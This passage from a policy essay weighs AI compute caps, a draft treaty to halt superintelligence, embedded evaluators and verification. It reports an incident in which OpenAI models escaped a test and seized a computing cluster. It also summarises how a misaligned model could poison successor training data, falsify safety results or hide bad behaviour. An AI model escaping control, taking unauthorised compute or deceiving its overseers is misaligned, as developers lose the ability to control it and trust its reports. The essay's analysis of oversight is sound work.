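Some of the lost research would have been useful, and using the compute to serve customers instead would only partly make up for the loss. Customers would get faster or cheaper service but wait longer for better models.

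In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) examines whether extra compute for safety has to come from capability research. In Gan's economic model, if going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research came within one percentage point of that, so slowing capability research adds very little safety in the model.

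That is a serious objection to the cap, but its strength depends on how much extra compute improves safety. If researchers mainly need time to study each generation of models, or if governments need time to respond, giving the safety team more chips is a poor substitute for delay.

A cap that applied only in the United States also raises the question of whether China would pull ahead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the US has a large enough lead to slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If both countries now spend the same share on research, a fourfold cut would still leave the US with 2.25 times as much research compute as China. But American companies compete with one another. If three of them split this reduced total equally and China pooled its chips, each American company would have only three-quarters as much research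 compute as the Chinese project. Parrack recognises pooling as a possible objection.

### The July 2026 incident

A cap would probably have allowed the test from which OpenAI's models escaped, because measuring a model's skill at cyberattacks doesn't in itself make the model more capable. The cap might have left OpenAI with more compute for monitoring, but it would not have required the company to isolate the test properly.

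The records needed to enforce a cap could have been more useful than the cap. IFP reports that the models took control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters. A log of every job and the agent that started it might have revealed work that no employee had ordered. Someone would have had to monitor the log continuously, since a report every two weeks could have come too late. OpenAI would also have had to keep the log where the models could not alter it.

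IFP's plan would probably not have moved any resources away from research, because the damage was modest, but it would have required OpenAI to report the incident. IFP says that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI required this. IFP supports the reporting rules in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, which would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, even if the model was only used internally.

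## A draft international agreement, and how compliance could be checked

A cap on research computing in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty meant to stop them all. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. They think superintelligence built with today's methods could lead to human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of this would be unacceptable. They would halt progress towards it until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition and begin as the only members of its executive council.

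### Limits on training and on research

The treaty would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill and a hundredth of the one in the ARCH Act. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

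Better algorithms would weaken this limit every year, as they would a cap on research compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take 10²² in about four years, too few for anyone to be monitoring. At the tenfold yearly gain that IFP thinks possible, that drop would take two years. One invention alone, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

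The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make the treaty harder to enforce. It exempts safe, specialised work, such as research on self-driving cars. The drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative.

### Counting chips and questioning researchers

Under the draft agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, tip-offs and inspections. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might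 do some of the monitoring.

Sixteen H100s, each doing about a thousand trillion operations a second, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the limit protects well against a large secret training run on one small cluster. But they would reach 10²² in about a week, so a small cluster could easily carry out a run that requires approval without getting it. Ten such clusters in different places could together reach 10²⁴ in about ten weeks, if linking them over the internet did not slow them down.

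Checking compliance with the research restrictions would depend more on people. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to interview them and for whistleblower programmes to reach them. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had been doing banned research.

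When AI is used to build AI, the checks are better at finding the new model than the research behind it.

| Activity | Main check | Would it probably work? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large successor | Inspectors at data centres | Yes |
| Using a new algorithm in an approved run | List of permitted methods | Often, if inspectors can examine the code |
| Testing ideas on 16 chips or fewer | Interviews and whistleblowers | Only if someone talks |
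| Having an existing model design a better algorithm | Interviews and whistleblowers | Only if someone talks |

The last activity is the most worrying. A model designing an algorithm is running rather than training, so it looks much like a model answering customers' questions to an inspector who counts operations. It may not even need a monitored facility, since 16 H100s have enough memory to run DeepSeek-R1.

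Automation also reduces the number of people who could report a secret project. Suppose each member of a team has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 members, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If AI lets ten people do the same work, the chance falls to about 10%.

Scher and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They say that once a model can do a large share of AI development, governments will have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive checks. They give this as a reason to act early. METR's findings at Anthropic a year later suggest that some of those checks may already be necessary.

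### Evaluators inside the company

Someone inside an AI company can see much more than someone outside it. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

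Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members have company equipment and workspace. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR's staff had less access during its eleven-week study, when, as Lorica notes, they could not use internal systems or unreleased models without restriction. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord in which they pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but OpenAI had not announced a plan to do so by October 19, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

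An embedded evaluator could see which model started an experiment, who approved it and what happened when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Records of computing use would help the evaluator check what staff said. If Anthropic finished a model on March 1 and promised to wait 14 days before using it for capability research, those records should show no such work by that model before March 15.

Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluator METR as they would with colleagues. That may be enough for routine questions, but an engineer who wants to report her own manager needs legal protection against dismissal and a direct way to contact the government, and METR can't provide either.

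Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may tell the public whether it considers a redaction justified. In its earlier study, METR could similarly disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information.

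Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She thinks companies' statements about safety are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should spend their time producing evidence about how dangerous the models are. Publishing it would let competitors copy good methods, let outside scientists join the argument, and show which evaluators are too friendly to the companies they examine. Cotra contributed to METR's investigation of the July incident, so she is also asking for scrutiny of her own work.

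### The comparison with bank supervision

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the examiners whom US regulators station inside the largest banks. Bank examiners work for the government, and obstructing one is a federal crime. Regulators can also order a bank to change its practices and fine it if it refuses. Anthropic, by contrast, invited METR in and could ask it to leave.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. However, METR takes no payment from Anthropic for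 this work and accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees.

A law could fix the lack of authority by making access compulsory and letting a regulator act on what evaluators find. Finding enough qualified people with no ties to the industry would take longer, because most experts on frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. Even bank examiners sometimes fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them.

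### What human approval requires

An older rule would make the people who run the research responsible. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, said that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This would let programmers keep using AI to write code, but a company could comply on paper by having an employee click a button.

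Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, point out that nobody has settled what makes such approval meaningful. Their paper, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, describes how a misaligned model could deceive its supervisors. It could plant harmful material in training data it writes for its successor, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report bad behaviour when checking another model.

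Suppose a model writes a million training documents, and 100 of them would give its successor a hidden goal. An employee reads 200 at random before she approves the training run. Her chance of seeing any of the 100 is about 2%, and she would still have to recognise what she was reading. She could ask another AI to read them all, but Clymer and colleagues say developers should not rely on AI to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.

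They recommend four safeguards:

- Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, even when AI does the work.
- They should have reliable tools for detecting AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.
- They should quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research.
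- They should be able to stop people or AI systems from stealing their critical software.

The first two should be in place by the time AI does most of a company's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that as the point when a company's productivity would suffer more from losing its AI agents than from laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic has probably reached that point. Kwa estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers 2.8 times as productive, which means they would produce 36% as much without it.

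The other two have a later deadline, when AI could improve itself to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and limited computing power. Catastrophic here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. According to the paper, most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so even the later deadline leaves less time than it seems to.

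The first safeguard comes closest to defining what approval should mean, but "thoroughly understand" is hard to audit. An embedded evaluator could check whether an approval was just a formality by asking the person who approved a training run to explain, without help from AI, where the data came from and what the safety tests measured.

### If rivals abroad carry on

None of this binds a developer in another country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The objection that rivals would go ahead is therefore a good argument against a long pause by one country, but a weaker one against a short delay or inspections that take little time.

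Supporters of a slowdown disagree about what to do first. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then, he would go as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down.

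Amodei wants to talk to China and restrict its access to chips at the same time. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei backs three export control measures: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, which would also help a treaty's inspectors. Anthropic argues that computing power is the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and that democracies have a large lead in it because of their own innovation and existing export controls.

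The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the thinking behind these controls, especially the belief that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins. A government that believes this has little reason to trust a treaty, and its rival has a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. A new chip industry could eventually make a treaty harder to enforce, because inspectors rely on there being few manufacturers to track where new chips go. In the short run, though, tight controls reduce the number of chips anyone could hide.

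Under the draft, countries that joined could get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that stayed out could face export controls and sanctions. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. It restricted trade in the chemicals it covered with countries that had not joined, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But industry soon found substitutes for those chemicals, and a government may see no substitute for superintelligence if it believes the technology would give it a decisive advantage.

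The talks so far have produced much less. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which leaves open the same question as the Beijing rule. A hotline could be valuable after a serious accident, but none of these results limits training or research.

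### Whether a deal could be verified

A treaty that nobody can check might be worse than none, because a country that obeyed it would fall behind one that cheated. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme for years. Nuclear missile treaties have worked better, partly because inspectors can count missiles.

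Large AI training runs, like missiles, are hard to hide from a foreign intelligence agency, because a hundred thousand H100s can draw 70 megawatts before cooling is counted. Research is harder to detect, as work on biological weapons is, because a good idea can come from a small team with little equipment. Critics who call verification unworkable are therefore largely right about research but largely wrong about big data centres.

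The drafters reply that no single check has to be perfect. Someone planning a secret project would have to hide its chips, electricity use and staff, and anyone caught could face sanctions or, in the extreme, action by other countries to disrupt the project. This argument is persuasive while building dangerous AI still takes thousands of chips, but it weakens as better algorithms reduce the number needed.

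Detection also has to come early enough for others to act. The draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using today's AI, but a government that openly quit could then start training almost at once. If countries instead dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, the drafters think rebuilding might take a decade or more. They accept the shorter warning time to keep AI's current benefits.

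Chinese inspectors in an American data centre might learn things that help Chinese developers, and American inspectors in China might learn things that help American ones. A government could also use its new powers over chips and researchers against its critics. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. That is a reason to want a treaty if superintelligence is close, but it would not protect researchers whose governments abuse the interviews. They would need narrow limits on what officials may ask and a court that could enforce them.

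### The July 2026 incident

The draft treaty would almost certainly have prohibited training the models that escaped from OpenAI's test, but it would not have made tests of existing models safer.

Embedded evaluators might have caught the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught it, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI for deception, wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the dates support its argument, since one of the models was an unreleased prototype. METR examined thousands of logs after the incident. If its staff had been at OpenAI in June, they might have seen the warnings at the time. But unless the law gave them or a regulator the power to stop the test, they could only have urged OpenAI to stop it.

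The Beijing rule would not have applied, because the models were not improving an AI system. The second of the four safeguards is more relevant, because the models took control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters. Clymer and colleagues also want developers to have a plan for restricting agents' access as soon as the developers detect suspicious activity. A plan that automatically suspended the test after the June alert would have prevented staff from choosing to continue it.
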